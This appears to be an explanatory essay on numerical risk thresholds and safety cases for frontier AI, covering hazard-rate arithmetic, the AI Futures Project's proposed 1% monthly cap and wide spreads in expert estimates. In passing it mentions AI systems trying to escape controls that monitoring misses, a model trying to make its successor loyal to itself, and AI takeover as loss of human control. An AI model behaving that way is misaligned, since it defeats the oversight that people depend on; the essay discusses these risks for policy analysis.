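# Fixed probability thresholds for catastrophe when risk estimates are uncertain

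## What a safety case and a probability threshold are

A probability threshold is a fixed number that a regulator or company compares with the estimated probability of a specified harm. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such thresholds for decades. More recently, researchers have proposed them for advanced AI systems, for harms ranging from thousands of deaths to human extinction. When a threshold decides whether an activity may go ahead, the organization that wants to carry it out often has to write a safety case, a document arguing that the probability is low enough.

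Suppose a company may keep training an AI system only while the probability of catastrophe in the coming month is below 1%. Two qualified assessors (people or bodies who estimate the risk for the purpose of the rule) read the same safety case and test results, but one estimates 0.3% and the other 3%. The 1% threshold alone does not determine whether the company may continue. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making a threshold specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on the verdict. A number alone does not meet that standard whenever the estimates fall on both sides of it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) makes a similar proposal, suggesting that a government could hold each AI company below 1% existential risk per month.

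### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In the usual procedure, as described in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer writes the case before a major decision, an independent party reviews it, and the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator, receives the result. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, so good test results are not a safety case unless the developer also explains why they show that the system is safe.

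Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an imaginary AI model open to anyone with a free online account. Under its objective, the risk is unacceptable if the model has a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The developer's argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it stays below a set of capability "red lines". As evidence, the developer offers the expert consultation that set the red lines, the results of capability tests, a report from outside testers who tried to break the system, and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release. The case's scope includes a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model. If the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case.

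The sketch takes a large step from a model failing capability tests in a laboratory to a real-world risk of one in ten million per year. Somebody has to judge how likely it is that the tests missed a skill or that the experts drew a red line in the wrong place. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration. They expect early safety cases to rely on qualitative objectives or on capability thresholds, which are triggers based on what an AI system can do rather than on the probability of harm.

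The definition in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) requires the estimated probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe to be below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1%. The paper mentions that one option is to assign a probability to each claim in the argument and combine these into an overall estimate. As an invented example, suppose the two assessors agree that there is a 10% chance that the system tries to escape its controls this month, and a 60% chance that an undetected attempt ends in catastrophe. One believes that monitoring would miss 5% of attempts, the other 50%. Multiplying each assessor's three probabilities gives overall estimates of 0.3% and 3%. The tenfold gap comes entirely from the claim about monitoring, which the company could test. Real disagreements will rarely be this simple, since assessors may also reject each other's list of steps.

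How thoroughly anyone looks for missing steps depends on the review. Clymer and colleagues worry that a developer will leave out important threats and that evaluators will not notice, so they want a third-party team to write an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventor meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. They would instead have developers build the safety case from the start of development through to decommissioning, so that it shapes the design. If a developer writes the case only at the end, it can become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision already made. Their approach seems right as engineering practice, but if the rule depends on a number, someone independent still needs to produce a competing estimate.

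AI developers have begun to use the language of safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

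### The parts of a threshold rule

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) surveys how other industries express such numbers. The table lists two of its examples alongside the AI figures already mentioned.

| Harm | Number | Unit of exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | flight-hour | US aviation, as given by Koessler and colleagues |
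| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | plant-year | UK nuclear, as given by Koessler and colleagues |
| Event with at least 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10 million | year | sketch by Buhl and colleagues |
| AI-caused catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | deployment window | example by Clymer and colleagues |
| Existential catastrophe | 1 in 100 | company-month | AI Futures Project |

Assessors need a workable definition of the harm. Clymer and colleagues count a catastrophe as caused by AI if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of the AI systems in question, and they leave the severity to be specified (billions of dollars in damage, or thousands of deaths). Two assessors with different events in mind can give probabilities that differ tenfold even if they agree about everything else.

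The unit of exposure, meaning the amount of activity to which the number applies, matters as much as the number. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% per company-month is roughly 14 in a million per hour of a company's operation, about 14,000 times the aviation figure. If the threshold applies to each company separately, the total risk can also grow with the number of companies.

A rule also has to specify its compliance statistic, the feature of an uncertain estimate that the regulator compares with the threshold. An assessor who is uncertain about the risk could report the mean, median or 95th percentile of their estimate, and these can fall on different sides of a 1% threshold.

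Proposals differ on who should estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project would have the government appoint third-party assessors with employee-level access to the companies. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, would use forecasting models built by an outside or government agency and able to read each laboratory's code and research notes. Under OpenAI's guidelines, several of the company's own senior managers examine the safety case and each can veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. If those managers were voting on a numerical limit, individual vetoes would let the most worried manager decide.

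Finally, thresholds differ in the consequence of a breach. If a threshold is a limit, breaching it forbids the activity, at least until the company has reduced the risk. A goal guides decisions, but a breach does not by itself forbid anything. According to Koessler and colleagues, US nuclear regulators use safety goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements. A breach can also have milder effects, such as a duty to notify the regulator or run further tests.

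Many industries use two thresholds. In the UK nuclear example, a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, regulators usually make operators reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This middle band spans a factor of 100, so two assessors whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can both place the risk inside it and agree on what the operator must do. A single limit could fall between their estimates, and they would then disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think AI risk estimates are still too unreliable for probability thresholds to determine decisions, and would use the thresholds only to inform them.

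### From a monthly rate to a total

A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a whole period. To get from the rate to the total, cut a period of length *t* into *n* short slices. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of getting through one slice is about 1 − *ht*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that figure raised to the power *n*. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−*ht*). Hence

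cumulative risk = 1 − exp(−hazard × time).

At 1% a month for twelve months, the exponent is −0.12 and the cumulative risk is 11.3%. Multiplying the monthly risk by the number of months gives 12%. This shortcut is accurate enough for small risks but not for large ones, and over ten years it gives an impossible 120%. The two assessors' monthly figures of 0.3% and 3% become 3.5% and 30% over a year.

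If the hazard rate changes from month to month, the sum of the monthly rates replaces hazard × time. Six months at 0.5% followed by six at 1.5% give the same 11.3% probability over the year as a steady 1%, but each of the last six months exceeds a monthly limit of 1%. A limit on the probability for the whole year would treat the two cases alike. Abaluck proposes forecasts at one, three, six and twelve months, which would help show whether the hazard is changing. A constant 1% hazard implies about 1%, 3%, 5.8% and 11.3%, and forecasts that rise faster than this mean the forecaster expects the hazard to grow.

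The strictness of a threshold also depends on the length of the deployment window in Clymer and colleagues' definition. A 0.1% threshold is strict for a two-year window, but for a one-month window renewed twelve times, it permits about a 1.2% risk of catastrophe in a year. Unless someone fixes the length of the window, a developer can meet the threshold by asking for shorter permissions.

### Chance, ignorance and disagreement

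An assessor who knew the hazard rate exactly still could not predict whether or when the catastrophe would happen. This is chance variation, like the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether a die is loaded or whether the true hazard rate is 0.3% or 3%. More research can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not chance variation.

Confusing a hazard rate with an assessor's probability for the next month produces wrong totals. An assessor who gives even odds to monthly hazard rates of 0.3% and 3% has a probability of about 1.65% for the next month, the average of the two. Whichever rate is true applies in every month, so her ten-year probability is the average of the ten-year totals for the two rates, 30% and 97%, which is 64%. Compounding 1.65% over the ten years wrongly gives 86%.

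If two assessors replace her, one sure of 0.3% and the other sure of 3%, the average is still 1.65%, but neither of them believes it. The single assessor can probably say which experiment would change her mind. The two confident assessors may each read the same experiment as support for their own estimate, because they disagree about what it is evidence of. Agreement between assessors doesn't prove that epistemic uncertainty is small either, since they may have learned the same methods and relied on the same few tests.

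### What a probability means when nothing has happened yet

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of many similar houses. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such records, and a period without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A company with a hazard rate of 0.3% a month has a 96% chance of getting through a year without catastrophe; at 3% a month, the chance is still 70%. One quiet year therefore favors the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.4. Ruling out a monthly rate of 1% or more at the 95% confidence level, from safe operation alone, would take about 300 catastrophe-free company-months, or 25 years for one company. The AI systems would also have to stay much the same throughout that time, which they don't. The AI Futures Project adds that evaluation after the fact is no use when a single failure is irreversible, so risk has to be estimated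 in advance.

That leaves models and expert judgment, and a probability that expresses a degree of belief. Such a probability still has a definite meaning. An assessor who says 3% considers the catastrophe as likely as drawing a marked ball from an urn in which 3 of 100 balls are marked. Her estimates must also follow the rules of probability, so she cannot give one route to that catastrophe a 5% chance or put the yearly risk below the monthly risk. Others can check her past forecasts on questions whose answers are now known. If events she gives a 3% chance happen about 3% of the time, her estimates deserve some trust, though skill at forecasting next year's test scores may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

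Degrees of belief also differ in how much evidence supports them. Forecasters use "resilience" to mean how well a probability would hold up against new information. After a workshop on AI scenarios, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published median forecasts from an average of five or six people per question, and warned that these had "low to moderate resilience". A 3% estimate that one good experiment could cut to 0.5% breaches a 1% limit, as does a 3% estimate that has survived years of attempts to refute it, unless the rule distinguishes between them.

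## Numerical limits proposed for AI catastrophe risk

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI development. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, then published a proposal with four options for domestic regulation. It drew them up in about a week and calls them tentative.

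Three of the options limit things an inspector can count. The government could impose a temporary pause on improving frontier models. It could instead make companies use, say, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they must publish. Or it could let them use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. The project regards all of these as imperfect proxies for the risk.

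The fourth option puts a limit on the risk. The third-party assessors, who have employee-level access, would each estimate the risk that a given company will create over a specific future period. The regulator would then require a weighted average of these estimates, with the same weights for every company, to stay below a monthly cap, for example 1%. The project describes this option as its best guess at the ideal regime, but says it needs more preparation than the others and is easier to get wrong.

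Using the same weights for assessors' estimates everywhere stops a government from choosing lenient assessors for a company it favors. The proposal does not specify the weights, though they can determine whether a company must stop. If one assessor estimates the risk at 0.3% and another at 3%, equal weights give an average of 1.65% and the company must stop, but giving the lower estimate 80% of the weight reduces the average to 0.84% and the company may continue.

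The fourth option has the advantage of rewarding anything that lowers the risk. A company could reduce its estimate by using safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, withdrawing a model that it caught trying to make its successor loyal to itself, or writing contingency plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. A quota on computing power rewards none of these measures. It also gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI could do more of the safety research.

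### Where the 1% comes from

The project based its example cap on what the United States could achieve alone if China did not regulate, not on a level of risk that the public would accept. It proposed adjusting the cap as China's behavior became clearer. The project itself calls the cap enormously high compared with the aviation standard.

Their calculation covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They suppose that this period lasts 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With safety cases in force, they suppose the chance falls to about 40% while the US stays ahead of China. They say this means an average risk of roughly 1% per month for each of three frontier companies.

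The post does not show the calculation, but the formula for cumulative risk reproduces the figure. A 40% total corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.40), or 0.511. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 0.511 divided by 54 is 0.95% per company-month.

The 18-month figure, however, assumes a takeoff at full speed, and the rule is meant to slow takeoff down. Elsewhere in the post, the project estimates that domestic regulation can add at most about a year. Adding a year gives 30 months, or 90 company-months. The same 40% total then allows only 0.57% per company-month, so a 1% cap would be nearly twice what the project's own target allows.

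The next table gives the total risk if every company runs at the same true rate throughout.

| True risk per company-month | One company, 18 months | Three companies, 18 months | Three companies, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | 15% | 24% |
| 1% | 17% | 42% | 60% |
| 3% | 42% | 81% | 94% |

If the assessors' weighted average is just under 1% a month but the true rate is 3%, the companies could comply and the total risk over 18 months would still be 81%, slightly worse than the 75% the project assumes with no regulation. Under its assumptions, a company at full speed creates a risk of about 2.6% a month, so assessors who underestimate by a factor of three would let it continue unchanged. The cap is meant to cut the monthly risk by a factor of 2.7, but published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that.

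If the assessors instead overestimate the risk, saying 1% when the truth is 0.3%, the total risk is 15%, and the companies have slowed down more than the 40% target required. By the project's reasoning, some of that delay would have reduced the American lead over China.

Dividing the total risk evenly across months also relies on an unstated assumption about the assessors' uncertainty. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be easy to control, with no risk of takeover, or hard to control, with an 80% chance of takeover over the 54 company-months. The total is again 40%. But in the hard case the monthly risk is about 3%, so an honest assessor starts at 1.5% and the company breaches the cap in its first month. If no takeover occurs, her estimate falls to about 0.5% by the end, because each month without one is some evidence for the easy case. The rule may therefore permit a 40% total risk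 or stop it at once, depending on how the uncertainty is structured.

The project allows the risk to change over time. It expects the early stages of takeoff to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the maximum above the 1% average. That higher cap would also allow more total risk. If three companies each run at 0.4% a month for nine months and 1.5% a month for the next nine, the total risk is still 40%, but the cap has to be 1.5% to allow this. All three could then run at 1.5% from the beginning, which would raise the total to 56%. Adding a budget for the whole period to the monthly cap would close this gap.

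### What the assessors would have to judge

The AI Futures Project finds an irreversible takeover hard to define because it expects AI to gain power in many small steps. A late marker, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, is easy to recognize, but governments may have lost the ability to intervene long before then. The project prefers early markers, such as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's own data center, or the US government losing the ability to shut down AI companies. It concedes that these are vaguer and may be harder to agree on. The choice of marker also affects the estimated probability. An assessor who thinks humans would recover from half of all early losses of control will give the early marker twice the probability of the final outcome.

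The authors' other reservations are mostly about institutions. AI companies will press the assessors to find their systems safe, and a body that can resist this pressure is difficult to build. A government could also use the system against a company it dislikes, and nobody could prove that the risk estimate was biased, because it is a judgment. A quota on computing power is less open to this abuse because everyone can see whether it applies equally. The authors worry that a poor version of the scheme would crowd out cruder limits that are harder to game.

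A monthly estimate would miss some dangers even if the assessors were good. A company can keep its risk low this month while neglecting research that will matter in two years. It can also develop a model safely, only for a thief to steal it or a competitor to train a copy on the model's answers. According to the post, such effects are hard to account for in a short-term assessment.

The scheme also depends on the supply of assessors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has produced a risk report with the cooperation of several companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that the report lacks the quantitative estimates the scheme would require. A reader commenting on the project's post adds that the only demonstrated case of employee-level access, METR's at Anthropic, is voluntary, so the company could narrow it just when an audit was about to constrain training. Another reader points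 to banking, where examiners have a legal right of entry. The objection seems fair, and the remedy would probably have to be a statute. One commenter estimates that it would take four to six years to get from a first bill to an enforceable rule, though another replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days.

### The older case for and against a number

Most of these difficulties were known before the project wrote about them. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues described the advantages of a limit on risk over other kinds of limits. It addresses the harm to society directly. It can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that companies don't spend heavily on one danger while neglecting an equal one. It also lets companies choose the cheapest way to become safe. And because the regulator fixes the number in advance, a company cannot decide what risk is acceptable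 after seeing its own estimate.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a company that can no longer argue about the limit has more reason to argue about the estimate, which is easy to dispute because there is little incident data and AI failures are poorly understood. They suggest bringing in more, and more diverse, outside assessors, or breaking a risk into steps and giving each step to different people. For a biological attack, separate assessors might judge the chances of conceiving the weapon, acquiring the material, multiplying it, preparing it and releasing it. This would make it harder for any one assessor to steer the overall estimate, but it would not protect against a shared bias. If all five estimates are too low by a factor of 1.6, their product is too low by a factor of about ten.

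There is also no obvious source for the number. Regulators in other fields have mostly copied each other's limits for the death of an individual, but for an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. They also point out that if each company has to answer only for the risk it adds to what its rivals would cause anyway, every company can behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. The AI Futures Project's scheme gives each company its own risk estimate, so its assessors would first have to decide whether to count only that added risk.

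Experts have shown limited support for a single risk threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presented 98 statements to specialists in the autumn of 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, drawn from government, business, academia and civil society. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the statement that there should be a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks averaged −0.67, one of the lowest scores in the survey. About 32% neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges.

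The participants generally wanted several types of threshold for different purposes, so this result is not a rejection of numbers. The AI Futures Project says that the best version of its own scheme would also have several, from catastrophe up to extinction. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Its clearest results concern who should be in charge of them. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average score, 1.56, followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, at 1.54. The statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43, but leaving it to governments alone also scored below zero, at −0.42.

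Survey respondents also strongly agreed (1.49) that a company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before deploying it, a much milder consequence than a ban. In a public consultation that ran alongside the survey, one participant complained that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

### Attempts to calculate a common threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive thresholds that all companies could share. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they begin with expected harm:

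expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI assistance minus the expected harm without it. This difference is then scaled according to who can use the model, so a model open to the public counts for more than one that only approved customers can use. A limit on expected harm treats a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. This works for cybercrime, where money is a reasonable measure of harm, but is hard to apply to extinction.

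Uncertainty grows quickly in Anterola and colleagues' cyber calculation. It starts from worldwide cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the other inputs are mostly their own illustrative guesses. They conclude that a model about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could stay under $1 billion of added harm per year only if safeguards cut its exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring. That implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. They warn against treating the percentage as precise and note that the $1 billion benchmark comes from legislation about single incidents, not annual totals.

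They base their lowest cyber threshold on a test that does not depend on the dollar figures. A model triggers stronger safeguards if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. GPT-5.5 did this in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, while no model released before 2026 had done it. The rule requires a lower confidence bound above zero, but a single success is enough to put the bound they use above zero. The number of attempts therefore matters a lot, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row and being treated as safe.

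Anterola and colleagues had too little evidence to defend any numerical threshold for biological weapons. For AI systems that automate AI research, they abandoned expected harm and proposed watching for a jump in the rate of AI progress. They had intended to base thresholds on harm, but could only support ones based on capability or progress.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best available methods for modeling AI risk. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually list the ways a system might fail, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose AI system because it operates in open-ended settings.

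One approach they describe uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked causes in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading to it. The network could calculate the chance that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set limit, and the result could trigger an audit or a pause. But the number of probabilities needed for an item grows exponentially with the number of factors that directly affect it. For ten yes-or-no factors, experts with hardly any historical data would have to supply a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

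### Exit conditions in international agreements

Members of a treaty to limit AI development must also decide when the risk is low enough to relax the limits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model. Under one option, the cap would rise if a council of safety experts approved. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years if AI development were unrestricted, and compare it with the chance if the agreement stayed in place.

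In Finke's example as printed, the agreement ends if extinction is substantially less likely with it than without it. This looks like a slip, because members would want to keep the agreement in that case. A sensible version would lift the restrictions once they no longer make a substantial difference to the likelihood of extinction. That test still compares two estimates instead of using a fixed number, so an error that affected both equally would do less damage than it would under a cap.

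The AI Futures Project's cap of 1% a month makes sense, if at all, only for a short and dangerous transition. Over the 25-year horizon, a single company that stayed at the cap would have about a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Finke doubts that states would bind themselves to such a council. They might weigh mass unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and they would see a binding verdict as a loss of sovereignty. Finke also found no model in existing agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, climate and the ozone layer. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly say how a single state may withdraw.

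Another condition Finke cites, from a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligent AI work. This condition includes no probability, and someone would have to judge when a consensus exists. Finke recommends setting the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

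### What companies and laws currently require

Few of the numbers in AI companies' own safety frameworks are probabilities. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. None of the companies expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. xAI came close by naming a severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but it gave no probability. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards either, such as a maximum rate at which users get around them.

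Where likelihood appears, it tends to be expressed in words. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms as low, medium, high or very high. Two assessors who put a risk at 0.3% and 3% might both call it "low", which would hide their tenfold disagreement. Verbal ratings make agreement easier to reach, but a regulator can't compare them with a 1% cap.

Stelling and colleagues describe company frameworks as of late 2025, and some companies have revised theirs since. The cyber wording that Anterola and colleagues collected in 2026 is similar. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which sounds quantitative but includes no figure. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

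Legislation has made these documents more important without setting a target probability for companies. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but according to Jackson and colleagues, it does not define those methods. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, do contain numbers. As Anterola and colleagues summarize the two laws, a catastrophic risk is one that contributes materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures define how severe an event must be to count, but do not limit how likely it may be.

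SB 53 could nevertheless give legal force to a numerical limit that a company set for itself. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that published a limit of 1% a month might therefore be legally exposed if an estimate came out at 2%. It would be harder to show that a company had broken a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their published commitments vague.

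Companies could also agree on a limit among themselves. The AI Futures Project suggests that once every company trusted the assessments, each could lower its risk a little in return for the others doing the same, though any one company could end the arrangement by racing again. Insurance is another possible route. A comment under the project's post mentions a proposal by Trout, Kvist and Dattani for a mutual insurer, owned by the laboratories, that would enforce safety standards. The insurer would need to estimate probabilities to set its premiums, and its owners would lose money if the estimates were too low. This gives them a reason to estimate the risk of a $1 billion cyberattack carefully, but not the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

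## How far apart estimates of catastrophe risk are

Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe commonly differ by a factor of ten. In two groups that researchers recruited for their opposing views, the estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Differences this large make it more likely that assessors will disagree about whether a risk exceeds a limit such as 1% a month. Such disputes would be rare if qualified assessors seldom differed by more than a factor of two.

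### Surveys and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research organization, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It kept the questions nearly identical in the first three rounds, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In 2023, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability, with no deadline, that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

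AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. The median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. Over fourteen months, a regulator would have seen the risk double if it followed the median but rise by about an eighth if it followed the mean.

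Individual researchers are much further apart. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the lower and upper quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1% and 25%, so even the middle half of the researchers span a factor of 25. The respondents are also self-selected, since about 10% of the 19,874 people AI Impacts invited replied. AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from frontier AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey drew on.

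The wording of a question can also change the answer a great deal. In the same survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the year was 2098, although the two descriptions sound nearly equivalent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction question.

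*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The median was 10%, and the answers varied far less than those of human experts. That agreement is weak evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text, probably including reports of the AI Impacts surveys. Abaluck's proposal to have forecasting models estimate each company's risk could have the same problem.

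The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the AI experts' median estimate was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, with a quarter of them estimating 0.25% or less and a quarter estimating 12% or more.

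The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel, and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports its answers from May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts answered once assuming AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and again assuming it matches or surpasses the best humans by then.

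Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a much looser definition. They counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global democratic collapse. They surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 and let them revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons.

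| Respondents | Harm | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | 10% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
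| AI experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The last row has the highest estimate and the shortest period, probably mostly because of how it defines catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute isolated the effect of the definition better by asking one panel about two sizes of harm with the same deadline. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 5% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress. The estimate for the smaller harm was therefore 12 to 62 times as high. Superforecasters gave the smaller harm a 70% chance, higher than the experts did, although in 2022 they had been more optimistic than the experts about extinction.

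Saeri and colleagues found that 18 of the 24 risks they asked about had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under current practices. They warn that small changes to their definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute tested whether long discussion would bring the two sides together. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" domain experts. They chose people who disagreed strongly, so the initial gap is probably wider than in an ordinary panel. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

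At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The ratio fell from 250 to about 170, but the debate did not cause all of that drop. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI risk began to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

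Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the skepticism about catastrophe risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas, such as the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will all try to preserve themselves. At a Harvard event in March 2026, Soares argued for about an hour, partly in response to a moderator's questions, that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Kestin and Soares found that 60% of the attendees with little prior knowledge raised their estimates afterwards and none of them lowered their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

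But the skeptics in the 2023 project barely changed their estimates, even though they could summarize the other side's case well. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They differed on whether AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

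Much of the gap was about timing. The median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance of at least one severe outcome from AI and the concerned group gave 40%. This question covered a broader set of outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, so timing cannot explain the whole difference. But people who nearly agree about the next thousand years can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about this century, and a monthly limit depends on the shorter period.

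The definition of catastrophe was also narrow. It covered only human extinction, or a fall below a million people or $1 trillion in annual output for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left a large and prosperous population would not count, even though the AI Futures Project's cap is meant to prevent that kind of loss of control. The skeptics' 0.12% therefore can't be used as an estimate for the cap without further questions.

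### When the spread changes the verdict

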